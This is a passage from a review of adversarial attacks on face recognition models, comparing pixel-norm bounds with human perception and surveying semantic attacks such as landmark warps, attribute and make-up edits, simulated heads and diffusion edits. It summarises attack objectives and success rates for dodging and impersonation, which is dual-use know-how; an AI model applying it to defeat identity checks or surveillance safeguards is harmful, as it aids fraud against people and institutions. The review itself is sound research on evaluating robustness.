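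The choice of ε has weaker support. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin trace the L-infinity bound to digital devices rounding off very small differences, and call the bound a reasonable but arbitrary choice. Rounding to whole steps justifies ignoring changes of up to half a step, but a limit of 8 steps needs a separate argument about human eyesight. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) notes that researchers usually pick ε without concrete reasons, and that a ranking of models may not hold at a slightly different ε. It proposes plotting robustness against ε, as RobFR does.

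### What the bound allows on a face image

On a 112 by 112 colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most about 6.1. The table compares four changes with both limits and shows how much a limit can differ from human judgement.

| Change | Largest change, in steps | L2 norm | Within L-infinity limit of 8? | Within L2 limit of 6.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
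| Every value up or down by 8 at random | 8 | 6.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Large squares, alternately 8 lighter and 8 darker | 8 | 6.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Every value raised by 20 | 20 | 15.2 | No | No |
| 12 black pixels turned white | 255 | 6.0 | No | Yes |

Raising every pixel value by 20 makes the photograph slightly brighter, as a longer exposure would. The person is clearly the same, but the change is two and a half times either limit. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel is even harder to notice. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 15 steps, the shift has an L2 norm of about 11, and values at the edge between dark hair and a pale forehead may change by more than 100 steps. A limit on pixel change therefore excludes many changes that preserve identity, and a model that passes a test within the limit may still fail on them.

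The bound can also allow changes that people notice. The L2 limit, for example, allows 12 white pixels scattered across a dark beard. The L-infinity limit excludes those pixels but allows the pattern of large squares, which would be much easier to see on a smooth cheek than random grain of the same strength. Rearranging the same changes across the face doesn't affect either norm, but it can affect how visible they are, because people notice edges, shapes and uneven skin.

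No other value of ε would fix both problems. An L2 limit of 15.2 would allow the brightening, but it would also let an attacker turn 77 black pixels white. Ruling out even one white pixel would require a limit below 1.73, which would also forbid brightening the picture by 3 steps.

### When small changes alter what people see

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether two pictures that are close in a norm always look alike. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small pictures of digits or objects. One group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw pictures that were about as close to the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples, but that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network.

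For the digits, a member of the team edited the pictures by hand, changing as few pixels as possible (the L0 norm counts changed pixels). For the objects, the researchers used gradient attacks and steered them towards pictures that scored either higher or lower on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. They did this by choosing the starting picture in the L2 test and by adjusting the picture after each step in the L-infinity test. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

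| Norm | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial example | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | About 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, objects | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, objects | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These limits were loose. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is about 25 steps, three times the usual 8. The L2 limit of 6 is close to the 6.1 calculated for faces, and on a face image it would allow an average change of about 8 steps per value. The pictures of objects had only 32 by 32 pixels, so the same limit allowed about 28. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that the attacks on the network might then fail too.

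A later study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), found a similar problem at 8 steps. It examined 2,629 adversarial pictures of small objects that had fooled a network trained to resist attack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the pictures, and the researchers judged 727 (28%) to be invalid tests because the original object had become unclear or another seemed to have appeared. Attacks on such a network may have to alter the features that people use, because the network no longer responds much to faint ones. A face image also has 12 times as many pixels as these pictures. The result therefore doesn't show that 8 steps can change whom a face appears to be, but researchers should check whether they can.

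### Are attackers bound by a norm?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes and found no compelling example. Someone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Someone on a watchlist trying to get past cameras and security guards can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Neither attacker has to stay close to a particular starting image. To pass for a specific person at a guarded checkpoint, an attacker would do better with a good prosthetic mask than with patterned glasses, because the mask could also fool the guard.

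An attacker can also leave the image unchanged and hope that the system makes an ordinary mistake. If the system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 (its false match rate), an attacker who can choose among 1,000 accounts can expect to match about one of them. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training did in RobFR, may make this attack easier.

A network hardened against bounded pixel changes can still fail against a less restricted attacker. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit-recognising network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only the background, by as much as they liked, the network got every picture wrong. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, and half the time they needed no more than six tries to cause an error.

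Carlini and colleagues agree that norm bounds are highly limited and don't match real threats well. They defend the bounds as a minimal test, arguing that a model that fails against bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, likewise calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

This argument for using small pixel changes as a minimal test is convincing when attackers can upload an image file, because they can make those changes as well as many larger ones. It is weaker when an attacker stands in front of a camera and can't set individual pixel values. A face model could fail the test even if that attacker has no usable attack.

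Defenders of the bound also hope that progress on bounded changes will carry over to other kinds. Mangal and colleagues cite cases where it has, and add that researchers can reuse the methods, for example by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel change it causes. Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of such progress in 2018. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity changes remained vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. Some benefit may carry over but be too small to protect a system. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* reports that even the bounded problem, which its inventors meant as an easy first step, remained largely unsolved in 2025.

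### What people notice on faces

The reason to keep changes faint is stronger for privacy tools. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) points out that people want their photographs to look good online, and that a system's owner might reject pictures with visible signs of tampering. But viewers of a profile picture rarely see the original next to it, so the altered picture can differ visibly from the original as long as it looks natural.

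Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues measured how often people detect such changes. Using 500 pairs of photographs from LFW, they ran four dodging attacks that work by sending queries to a FaceNet-type network, and varied how large a change each attack could make. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one. They then judged 10 more faces, one at a time, as digitally altered or not, or said that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority decided the answer. Each attack involved 110 workers and 100 faces.

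The table shows some of the results in order of average L2 change. The researchers don't state their pixel scale, so these values aren't comparable with the 6.1 above. The last column is the share of all faces, altered and unaltered, that the majority judged correctly.

| Attack | Average L2 change | Attack success | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 4.78 | 97.8% | 59% |
| Bandits | 4.96 | 89.2% | 42% |
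| NES | 5.92 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Bandits | 6.75 | 99.8% | 54% |
| NES | 7.14 | 100% | 66% |
| Square | 8.49 | 85.8% | 71% |
| NES | 9.14 | 100% | 82% |
| Square | 10.02 | 93.0% | 60% |
| Square | 11.60 | 96.0% | 95% |
| Square | 14.97 | 99.8% | 97% |

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack succeeded every time while escaping detection, but the Bandits attack came very close. It fooled the network on 99.8% of pairs, and people judged 54% of the faces correctly, which is within the range of guessing for 100 faces.

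In this study, the L2 norm was a fair guide to whether people noticed the attacks, all of which search for small, noise-like changes. The detection rate stayed near 50%, where people are guessing, up to an L2 change of about 5, then climbed, and was at least 95% from 11.6 upwards. The one clear exception was Square at 10.02, where people did much worse than they had with smaller changes. The study concludes that the L2 norm is a poor measure of visibility because the detection rate doesn't rise in proportion to it, but a rate that starts near 50% and can't exceed 100% can't keep rising in a straight line. The study didn't test brightening, shifts or a few white pixels, where the norm and human judgement should differ most. Structural dissimilarity, a second measure, rose almost in step with the L2 norm and so added little. The workers found alterations easier to spot on brightly lit faces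 with a lot of visible skin.

In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020), Li, Khalil and colleagues asked how often one person can impersonate another without visibly changing the image. They attacked the complete VGG-Face classifier and measured the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a 0–255 scale. From looking at sample pictures, they judged that the noise became easy to see above 2, but they didn't test this limit on other viewers.

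In ten random samples of 100 celebrities, attackers reached an average of 39.9% of their targets within 2 steps and 10.4% within 1.5. The rate varied greatly between attackers. Within 2 steps, a photograph of the actress Abbie Cornish could pass for 58% of the other celebrities, but one of the composer A. R. Rahman could pass for only 6.5%. Young white men reached 25.7% of other young white men within 1.5 steps. Within 2 steps, they reached about 40% of older white men and of young white women, but 31.9% of young black men. Li and colleagues think the network relied heavily on colour, and suggest that Cornish had an advantage because the collection contains more white people than people of other races.

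Impersonation became much harder when one pattern had to work on several photographs of the attacker. When each pixel could change by at most 2 steps, the success rate fell from 39.9% for one photograph to 2.3% for two and 0.6% for three. An attacker who can't predict exactly what picture a camera will take needs a pattern that works on more than one.

These rates probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. On every ordinary model in RobFR, half of all impersonation attempts needed an average change of less than 1 step. Li and colleagues' attack had to fool a complete classifier instead of passing a single comparison, and it rounded the change to whole steps while running, which makes very faint patterns hard to produce. There is also little agreement about how much change is visible. By Li and colleagues' limit of 2, an L-infinity bound of 8, which allows a root-mean-square change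 of up to 8, permits noise four times too strong.

### Measures closer to perception

The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to account for patterns in the picture. It compares small patches of two greyscale pictures and averages the results. Let m and m′ be a patch's average brightness before and after the change, s and s′ its standard deviations, and v the covariance between the two versions. In its usual form, the score of a patch is

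(2mm′ + C₁)/(m² + m′² + C₁) × (2v + C₂)/(s² + s′² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. Identical patches score 1.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) corrects some of the errors of a norm. Raising every value by 20 in a patch with an average brightness of 120 gives an SSIM score of 0.99, even though both norm limits forbid it. Random noise of 8 steps scores about 0.63 on a smooth patch of cheek with a standard deviation of 5, but 0.99 on a patch of hair with a standard deviation of 50. People also find noise easier to see on smooth skin than in hair. (These scores use the standard constants, 6.5 and 58.5.)

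SSIM scores can be wrong in other ways. Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of only 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy of it. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95 against the original. Adding uniform noise to the original gave a lower score, 0.87, although it still showed the same person. One likely reason is that a face swap leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, and SSIM averages over the whole picture.

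PASS, the score used in the LOTS experiments, addresses the problem of rotations and shifts. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, designed it to measure whether an altered picture is a plausible view of the same thing. They give the example of an operator of a face verification system, who would accept a change of viewpoint but would notice a stretched or very noisy face. PASS first lines up the altered picture x′ with the original x, using a transformation ψ that can shift, rotate, scale or tilt it, and then computes

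PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′, x), x)

Alignment doesn't help with a face swap, because the two faces are already in the same position. *Facial Attributes* (2018) counts an altered face picture as adversarial if its PASS score is at least 0.95, and the swapped face would score about that. In the LOTS experiments, Rozsa and colleagues also converted the pictures to greyscale before scoring them, so a greenish tint that left the brightness unchanged would not have lowered the score. The right cutoff for PASS may vary with the network and the dataset, much as ε does.

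LPIPS, the network-based measure that LowKey uses, is tied more closely to human judgement because its developers fitted the weights of the network's features to people's judgements of which pictures look more alike. It can account for texture and colour in ways that SSIM can't, but the network that computes it may itself be open to attack. Gilmer and colleagues note that it is awkward to use such networks to measure how robust similar networks are. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker could fool the recognition model and the similarity model at once, so a certificate that relied on the similarity model would prove nothing. One of their main reasons for keeping norm bounds is that they doubt anyone can formally define similarity of meaning between pictures in general.

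Researchers can also ask people how similar images look. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses these judgements to guide the attack, and reports that the search needs only a few rounds. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with human participants alongside any automatic measure. Such studies cost more than computing a norm, and their results depend on how long people look and whether they expect tampering.

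### Lookalikes and twins

The argument for limiting pixel change starts with a photograph whose subject everyone agrees on and applies the same correct answer to slightly altered copies. With identical twins, viewers may disagree even before an attack. If researchers define the correct answer as the person who stood in front of the camera, it stays the same even when an attacker replaces the whole face, and no model could be expected to recover it from the result. If they define it as the person viewers recognise, a photograph of a twin may have no single correct answer to apply to the altered copies.

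Lookalikes also make success rates harder to interpret. In the earlier example, an attack had to move a woman's embedding about 14 degrees to match a stranger at ArcFace's threshold of 73.5 degrees. A lookalike at 75.5 degrees would require a move of only 2 degrees, and a twin at 60 degrees would match without any change. A test that includes pairs the model already accepts would count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Li and colleagues' results for people of the same sex, age group and skin colour suggest that resemblance makes impersonation easier, as does the LOTS finding that some faces need unusually small changes. But people in the same broad group are seldom lookalikes, and there is no known study of how large a pixel change is needed to make a model confuse twins.

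If an attack makes a model mistake one twin for the other, a human checker might well have made the same mistake. The error would still matter to a bank, but it would be poor evidence that the model recognizes faces differently from the way people do.

A small change could remove the detail that distinguishes one twin from the other. Suppose one twin has a faint 3-by-3-pixel mole that is 8 steps darker than the surrounding skin. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 8 can erase it with an L2 change of only 0.16. Most viewers would notice nothing, but the twins' mother might identify the photograph as the other twin.

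## How do attacks that change meaningful features differ?

The phrase "preserves semantic content" can describe two kinds of attack. A pixel-space attack with a tight norm bound barely changes the image, so the person's hair, expression and lighting stay the same. A semantic attack makes a change that people can see and name, such as darker lipstick or a turned head, and relies on them still recognising the person.

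### Searching over settings instead of pixels

A pixel-space dodging attack searches over pixel values within a norm bound. In a semantic attack, a program G redraws the photograph according to a list of settings, θ. The program may be a renderer, which draws a face from a three-dimensional model, or a generator network. To dodge recognition, the attacker looks for the θ that will

maximise ‖f(G(x, θ)) − f(xʳ)‖² subject to θ ∈ Θ and G(x, θ) ∈ S(x)

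Here Θ is the permitted range of settings, such as head turns of up to 90 degrees, and S(x) is the set of pictures that people accept as showing the person in x. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) uses a set like S(x) to define adversarial examples in general. It treats the norm bound as a special case, in which the limit on pixel change keeps the picture inside the set.

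A pixel attack on a 112 by 112 face searches 37,632 dimensions, while a semantic attack may search only a few dozen. Their limits also differ, because a semantic setting such as head angle can stay well within its range while changing every pixel value by a large amount. The most important difference is that a computer can check a norm, but only people can judge whether a picture belongs to S(x). Attackers usually leave that condition out of the search and assume that a natural-looking edit meets it.

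### Moving facial landmarks

*Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2018) changes the shape of a face instead of its colours. A landmark detector marks 68 points on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and jaw. The attacker chooses how far to move each point horizontally and vertically, which makes 136 numbers in total, and a smooth warp shifts the rest of the image to match.

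The target was a classifier, so the attacker raised its loss J for the correct person. If uᵢ is the movement of landmark i and T(x, u) is the warped photograph, the attacker looks for the movements that will

maximise J(T(x, u)) − λ · (‖u₁‖² + … + ‖u₆₈‖²)/68

The second term discourages large movements. Like a pixel attack, the search repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, but it computes the gradient with respect to landmark positions.

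Moving each point independently can distort a face badly. A second version therefore moves or stretches five whole parts of the face, such as the nose or the mouth. Each part has two numbers for its position and two for its width and height, so 20 numbers describe the change. This version doesn't limit how far a part may move, because Dabouei and colleagues considered grouping the points enough to keep the face natural.

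When the attacker had full access to a network trained on the faces of 10,575 people, the first version fooled it on 99.86% of photographs and the second on 99.96%. In the first version, moving only the nose landmarks worked 82.5% of the time, and moving only the jaw landmarks worked 12.5% of the time. An earlier attack that moves every pixel separately succeeded 99.18% of the time but took 27 seconds per picture, compared with about an eighth of a second for the landmark attacks.

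Verification systems can also fail to match a warped face to the original. *AdvBiom* (2023) shows an example from the grouped version with an ArcFace similarity of 0.33 to the original, just below a threshold of 0.36 set for one false match in 1,000. The pair would still match at the looser RobFR threshold of 0.284. *RAF* (2022) uses warps such as a raised eyebrow and reports that moving some landmarks very slightly can be enough for both dodging and impersonation.

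### Editing an attribute

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a generator that can add or remove a named attribute, such as blonde hair, pale skin or a smile. They chose 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours, that they considered independent of identity, and tried to make photographs of 1,280 celebrities match other people.

They first searched over the strength of a single attribute, such as how blonde the hair is. This almost never worked. The success rate was 0.08% on a 101-layer network with a threshold set for one false match in 1,000.

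They then searched inside the generator. Let a be the generator's internal features for the original photograph and b the features for the edited one. The attacker mixes them with

h = β ⊙ a + (1 − β) ⊙ b

where each entry of β is between 0 and 1 and the attacker chooses every entry separately. The generator turns h back into a picture. A further term in the loss discourages neighbouring entries of β from differing too much. This search succeeded every time.

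The contrast raises doubts about how semantic the attack is. With the generator's usual layer sizes, β has about 200,000 entries for a 112 by 112 picture, more than five times the number of pixel values. Qiu and colleagues also tested the finished edits before mixing. They counted a pair as a success if any of its 17 edits worked, yet no more than 0.31% of pairs succeeded on any of four networks. The visible edit therefore contributed almost nothing to the impersonation. The attack succeeded because the attacker could adjust very many fine details, as in a pixel-space attack.

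Attacks succeeded more often with some attributes than with others. At a threshold of one false match in 10,000, attacks that used pale skin or eyeglasses remained effective, while those that used a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than in colour. Another explanation is that changing skin tone alters features across the whole face, while opening the mouth alters few. The attack mixes the features of the original and edited images, and mixing has no effect where those features are the same.

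*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) combines five attributes: a smile, glasses, a moustache, blur and pale skin. Its generator represents each attribute as a vector of 512 numbers, and small trained networks add noise to these vectors. At each step, the method updates the attribute that brings the embedding closest to the target's. It balances the attack against a penalty that keeps each noisy vector short and close in direction to the original. In tests on models not used to build the pictures, the attack succeeded 31.8% to 50.2% of the time.

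### Adding make-up

Make-up can disguise an attack well because people expect to see it on faces and it varies widely. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the generator in *Adv-Makeup* (Yin et al., 2021) adds eye shadow and is trained with meta-learning to help the attack work on unfamiliar models. Yin and colleagues reported improved black-box success, including on commercial systems.

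In *Protecting Facial Privacy*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) later tested Adv-Makeup against four face models on two photo datasets. Adv-Makeup did worse than projected gradient descent, a standard pixel-space attack, in all eight tests.

Hu and colleagues proposed AMT-GAN, which copies the make-up from a reference photograph onto the whole face while moving the face's embedding towards that of a target person. Make-up generators normally learn to preserve the underlying face by removing the make-up they added and reconstructing the original image. The adversarial pattern disrupts this reconstruction, so they added a network that removes the pattern first.

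AMT-GAN needs much larger pixel changes than the privacy tool TIP-IM. Hu and colleagues' signal-to-noise figures correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 27 steps for AMT-GAN and fewer than 6 for TIP-IM. Most of that difference comes from the make-up, since an ordinary make-up generator changed pictures by about as much. AMT-GAN did better than TIP-IM on a statistical measure of how natural a set of pictures looks. It worked best on photographs of women because its training set contained more of them.

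### Rendering faces in a simulator

With a real photograph, viewers can dispute whether an edited face still belongs to the same person. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, avoided this problem by rendering both pictures from one synthetic head. Let s describe the head's shape and skin texture, and let v₁ and v₂ describe two views of it. A renderer R draws the pictures, and the search looks for the settings that will

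minimise cos(f(R(s, v₁)), f(R(s, v₂)))

Both pictures use the same s, so they show the same person. If the cosine falls below the threshold, the model has made an error.

The search draws several lists of settings at random around its current best guess, renders the faces, and moves the guess towards the lists that gave the lowest similarity. This doesn't require gradients from the renderer. The search stops at the first failure or after 200 rounds.

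Ruiz and colleagues first compared a frontal view with a profile while varying 15 numbers for shape and 15 for texture. The network, trained with ArcFace's loss, was 99.1% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild and correctly matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen synthetic heads. But in 64 of 100 runs, their search found a head that the network failed to match.

The search could then vary 62 numbers, including how far the head turned and tilted. It found a failure in 42% to 66% of runs across four networks. The simulator can also control lighting, but these searches did not vary it.

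Failures sometimes formed connected regions. Ruiz and colleagues started from one failing head and tested its neighbours on a grid, then the neighbours of any that also failed. When they varied just two numbers, only one of the four networks had such a region.

A weakness found with simulated faces may not exist with real photographs. To test this, Ruiz and colleagues trained two networks on real photographs after removing faces turned strongly to one side, a different side for each network. They then tested both on synthetic heads at every angle. Compared with a normally trained network, each did worst on the side missing from its training, so the simulator had exposed a gap caused by real data. They checked only head angle this way, and they acknowledge that shape and texture are much harder to verify because no real collection contains a close match for every synthetic face.

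### Editing with diffusion models

Recent methods use diffusion models, which can redraw a face to follow a written instruction. *Flux-Guard* first runs a diffusion model backwards to find a starting point from which the model would reproduce the photograph. It then runs the model forwards in 25 steps. The first 5 preserve the layout of the face, and the next 15 apply an instruction such as "wearing glasses and lipstick" to a selected region.

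The attack itself comes in the last 5 steps. The method repeatedly adjusts the model's compressed version of the picture to minimise

ω · (1 − C) + λ · P

where C is the average cosine similarity to the target on three surrogate models, and P measures how far the picture has moved from the edited but unattacked version. The weight ω falls when P becomes too large. The instruction thus produces the visible edit, and a separate search for fine changes produces most or all of the impersonation.

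Flux-Guard's success rate on photographs from CelebA-HQ averaged 86.5% across four models, each of which served in turn as the unseen target. Adv-Diffusion, a diffusion method from 2024, averaged 56.8% in the same test. Flux-Guard did less well when a system had to search a gallery of 504 photographs. The chosen target came first in 58.5% of searches and among the first five in 86.0%.

### Do semantic attacks transfer better?

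Researchers claim that the main advantage of semantic attacks is better transfer. The table shows average impersonation rates on systems that were not used to build the pictures. The pixel-space column gives the rate for the best pixel-space attack in each comparison.

| Tested by | Target | False match rate | Pixel-space attack | Semantic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Face++ | 1 in 1,000 | 56.1% | 67.7% (SemanticAdv) |
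| Qiu and colleagues | Aliyun | 1 in 10,000 | 18.0% | 19.5% (SemanticAdv) |
| Jia and colleagues | Three open models, FFHQ photographs | 1 in 100 | 14.6% | 42.7% (Adv-Attribute) |
| Jia and colleagues | Three open models, FFHQ photographs | 1 in 100 | 14.6% | 9.4% (SemanticAdv) |
| Hu and colleagues | Four open models, CelebA-HQ photographs | 1 in 100 | 45.3% | 44.9% (AMT-GAN) |
| Hu and colleagues | Four open models, LADN photographs | 1 in 100 | 54.9% | 60.8% (AMT-GAN) |
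| *Flux-Guard* | Four open models, CelebA-HQ photographs | 1 in 100 | 53.1% | 86.5% (Flux-Guard) |
| *Flux-Guard* | Four open models, LADN photographs | 1 in 100 | 41.5% | 75.6% (Flux-Guard) |

Each new method did well in its inventors' tests, but did not always keep its advantage when others tested it. SemanticAdv beat every pixel-space attack that Qiu and colleagues tried, but in tests by Jia and colleagues it did worse than projected gradient descent on two of three models.

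The results for pixel-space attacks also vary between papers. Hu and colleagues report that TIP-IM succeeded 40.7% of the time against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ, while *Flux-Guard* reports 11.5%, although both used the same surrogates and a false match rate of one in 100. On the other three models, *Flux-Guard* reports higher rates for TIP-IM than Hu and colleagues do. Because results for the same attack can differ this much, a lead of a few points doesn't show that one attack is better than another.

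Jia and colleagues came closest to a comparison on equal terms, because they tried to match the size of the pixel changes. They report slightly lower mean squared errors for Adv-Attribute than for the pixel-space attacks. If the errors are on the usual scale, they correspond to average changes of about 8 steps and 9 to 10 steps, respectively. But the pixel-space attacks were basic and lacked the random transformations, dropout or large sets of surrogates that improve transfer. Zhou and colleagues' pixel-space attack, which used 17 surrogates, reached 90.8% on FaceNet with a limit of 10 steps and a threshold of one false match in 1,000. Flux-Guard reached 62.9% on the same model at the looser threshold of one in 100. The photographs and surrogates differed, so these results don't show that the pixel-space attack is better, but they show that semantic edits aren't necessary for good transfer.

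The point at which the attacker stops searching can matter more than the kind of attack. Qiu and colleagues first stopped each search as soon as the surrogate accepted the picture at a threshold of one false match in 1,000. A second network at the same false match rate accepted 10.8% of the pictures from their attack, SemanticAdv, and 3.2% of those from Carlini and Wagner's pixel-space attack. When they continued until the surrogate accepted the pictures at one in 10,000, the rates on the second network rose to 86.2% and 53.0%. But when the second network also used the stricter threshold, SemanticAdv's rate fell to 0.5%. A picture transfers well if the search has pushed it far past the target system's threshold.

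Another test suggests that editing meaningful features is not what makes an attack transfer better. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports that an attack confined to a small patch of the face transferred better than both SemanticAdv and Adv-Attribute. It attributes the better transfer to concentrating the change in one area instead of spreading it over the whole image.

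No known study compares the two kinds of attack with the same surrogate models, equally noticeable changes and the strongest available methods, while checking that people still recognise the person in the image.

### Filters and ordinary use

Blurring or compressing a photograph removes fine patterns but leaves lipstick and the shape of a nose in place, so semantic attacks should survive these filters better than pixel-space attacks. Most of the evidence supports this, but the advantage was small when Qiu and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blurring and a reduced number of colour levels. At a threshold of one false match in 1,000, both SemanticAdv and the pixel-space attack still worked well, and at one in 10,000 SemanticAdv was only marginally ahead.

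*Flux-Guard* reports a larger lead over the other methods it tested when the images are passed through two smoothing filters, JPEG compression or the purifier DiffPure. Shapira and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since DiffPure helped only against the attack that used hidden pixel noise. But the attacks in these tests were not designed to get past these defenses, and an attacker who adapts to them could remove much of the difference.

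Researchers also argue that semantic failures are more likely to happen in ordinary use, because people turn their heads and wear make-up every day, whereas random noise almost never lines up with a network's gradient. But an ordinary change is much less harmful than one an attacker has searched for. In Ruiz and colleagues' larger test, one of 1,000 randomly chosen settings fooled the main network, while the search found 51 failures in 12,587 tries. Failures were rare with both methods, and only about four times as common per try with the search.

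*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested real make-up on camera, using a natural-looking design found by computer search and applied with a make-up artist's help. In frames where the system detected a face, it identified participants 47.6% of the time when they wore no make-up, 33.7% when they wore randomly chosen make-up, and 1.2% when they wore the computer-selected design. Ordinary make-up can therefore cause some failures, but the almost complete failure required a search. The system also missed people without make-up in more than half of these frames, which suggests difficult filming conditions or a strict threshold.

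### Is it still the same person?

The main objection to semantic attacks is that the edit may change who the person appears to be. If moving a man's nose and eyes makes him look like someone else, a model that no longer matches him to his old photograph may not be wrong. This objection is much harder to make against a pixel-space attack of one or two steps.

Dabouei and colleagues' own results support the objection. They varied eight features of face shape, such as the distance between the eyes and the size of the mouth, and found that the network was most confident when each was close to its true value. They conclude that landmark positions contain the most useful information for identifying someone. An attack that moves those landmarks may therefore remove the evidence that a careful human observer would use.

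Impersonation raises a further difficulty because the search rewards any change that brings the embedding closer to the target's. If the generator can draw many different faces, it can do this by making the attacker look like the target. Song and colleagues' generator may have succeeded partly in this way.

Good transfer between models is hard to interpret for semantic attacks. A picture that really looked like the target would fool almost every accurate face model, even after blurring or compression. Transfer and resistance to such processing, which researchers present as strengths of these attacks, are therefore also what one would expect if the edits had changed the person's apparent identity.

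Asking people whether the original and altered photographs show the same person could separate these explanations, but Dabouei, Qiu, Jia, Hu and their colleagues did not do this for their attacks on real photographs, and *Flux-Guard* includes no such test. Qiu and colleagues did run a study in which 77 participants saw an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. At the strictest setting, participants chose the SemanticAdv picture over the original in 39.1% of trials and the pixel-space picture over the original in 30.3%. If the altered pictures had looked as good as the originals, these figures would have been about 50%. A convincing photograph of a different person could also have scored 50%, so the study measured image quality rather than identity.

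This gap partly reflects the wider field, where Wei and colleagues say that evaluation of methods for hiding a person's identity is fragmented and call for standard benchmarks. They also define success as preventing recognition by a machine or by a human observer. A face that friends no longer recognise would therefore be a success for some privacy tools, but it would invalidate a test of whether a model makes mistakes.

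Researchers have three main replies. The first is to choose edits that should not change identity. Qiu and colleagues selected their attributes for this reason, and Jia and colleagues state that their generator's edits preserve identity. That is a reasonable assumption for hair colour or a smile, but the search may also have made other changes, and nobody checked the final pictures.

Another reply is to keep the real person fixed, as in the make-up experiment, where the same participant stood in front of the camera throughout. Any failure to identify the participant was therefore an error, and this is the error that matters to someone running a watchlist. The experiment doesn't show that the system did worse than a person would, because make-up can disguise people from human observers too.

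Ruiz and colleagues' simulator leaves the least doubt about who is in the picture, but even there a person might make the same mistake as the model. The search favoured heads with long noses or tucked jaws, and some of these features hardly show from the front, so a viewer who saw only the frontal picture would have little reason to expect that profile. The model's answer is wrong because the simulator determines who is in each picture, but the two pictures may not contain enough information for anyone to get it right.

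### Two kinds of weakness

A successful pixel-space attack shows that a model relies on patterns that people ignore. If people still recognise the person after a successful semantic attack, the attack can show that the model hasn't learned that a change such as a turned head or new make-up doesn't make someone a different person. More varied training photographs may reduce this incomplete invariance, which Ruiz and colleagues produced deliberately by removing turned faces from the training set.

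Several attacks that researchers call semantic mostly reveal the first weakness. SemanticAdv's plain edits almost never achieved impersonation, and Flux-Guard adds its adversarial changes after the visible edit. The simulator and the make-up experiment are better evidence of incomplete invariance, because the search was limited to changes that a real head or a make-up artist could produce.

Training a model to resist pixel changes has given partial protection against semantic ones. Dabouei and colleagues tested their attacks on networks hardened with three versions of adversarial training. The training cut the landmark attack's success rate from 99.9% to about 55%, and the grouped version's from almost 100% to between 62% and 67%. A one-step pixel-space attack succeeded only 16% to 19% of the time against the same defences.

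Qiu and colleagues found that hardening a network with pixel changes gave almost no protection against SemanticAdv. Their network recognised 10 people and was hardened using changes of up to 8 steps. It identified 46.7% of photographs correctly under a pixel-space attack and 10% under SemanticAdv, which is no better than guessing. The percentages suggest that the test used only about 30 photographs. SemanticAdv images also evaded a detector that looks for responses inconsistent with a face's visible attributes. The detector caught 8% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary photographs, but it caught only 12% of pixel-space attacks.

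In Jia and colleagues' transfer tests, Adv-Attribute succeeded 53% to 63% of the time against one adversarially trained model and 26% to 34% against another. The first model may have been poor at telling people apart, since even the one-step pixel-space attack succeeded at least 20% of the time against it, compared with no more than 5.1% against ordinary models. SemanticAdv had the lowest success rate of all the attacks on the first model, so a visible edit is not enough by itself to defeat adversarial training.

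There is even less evidence on whether training on semantic changes protects a model against pixel-space attacks. Shapira and colleagues combined semantic and pixel-space changes in training, so their results don't isolate the effect of either. No known study has trained a face model on semantic changes alone and then tested it against bounded pixel changes.
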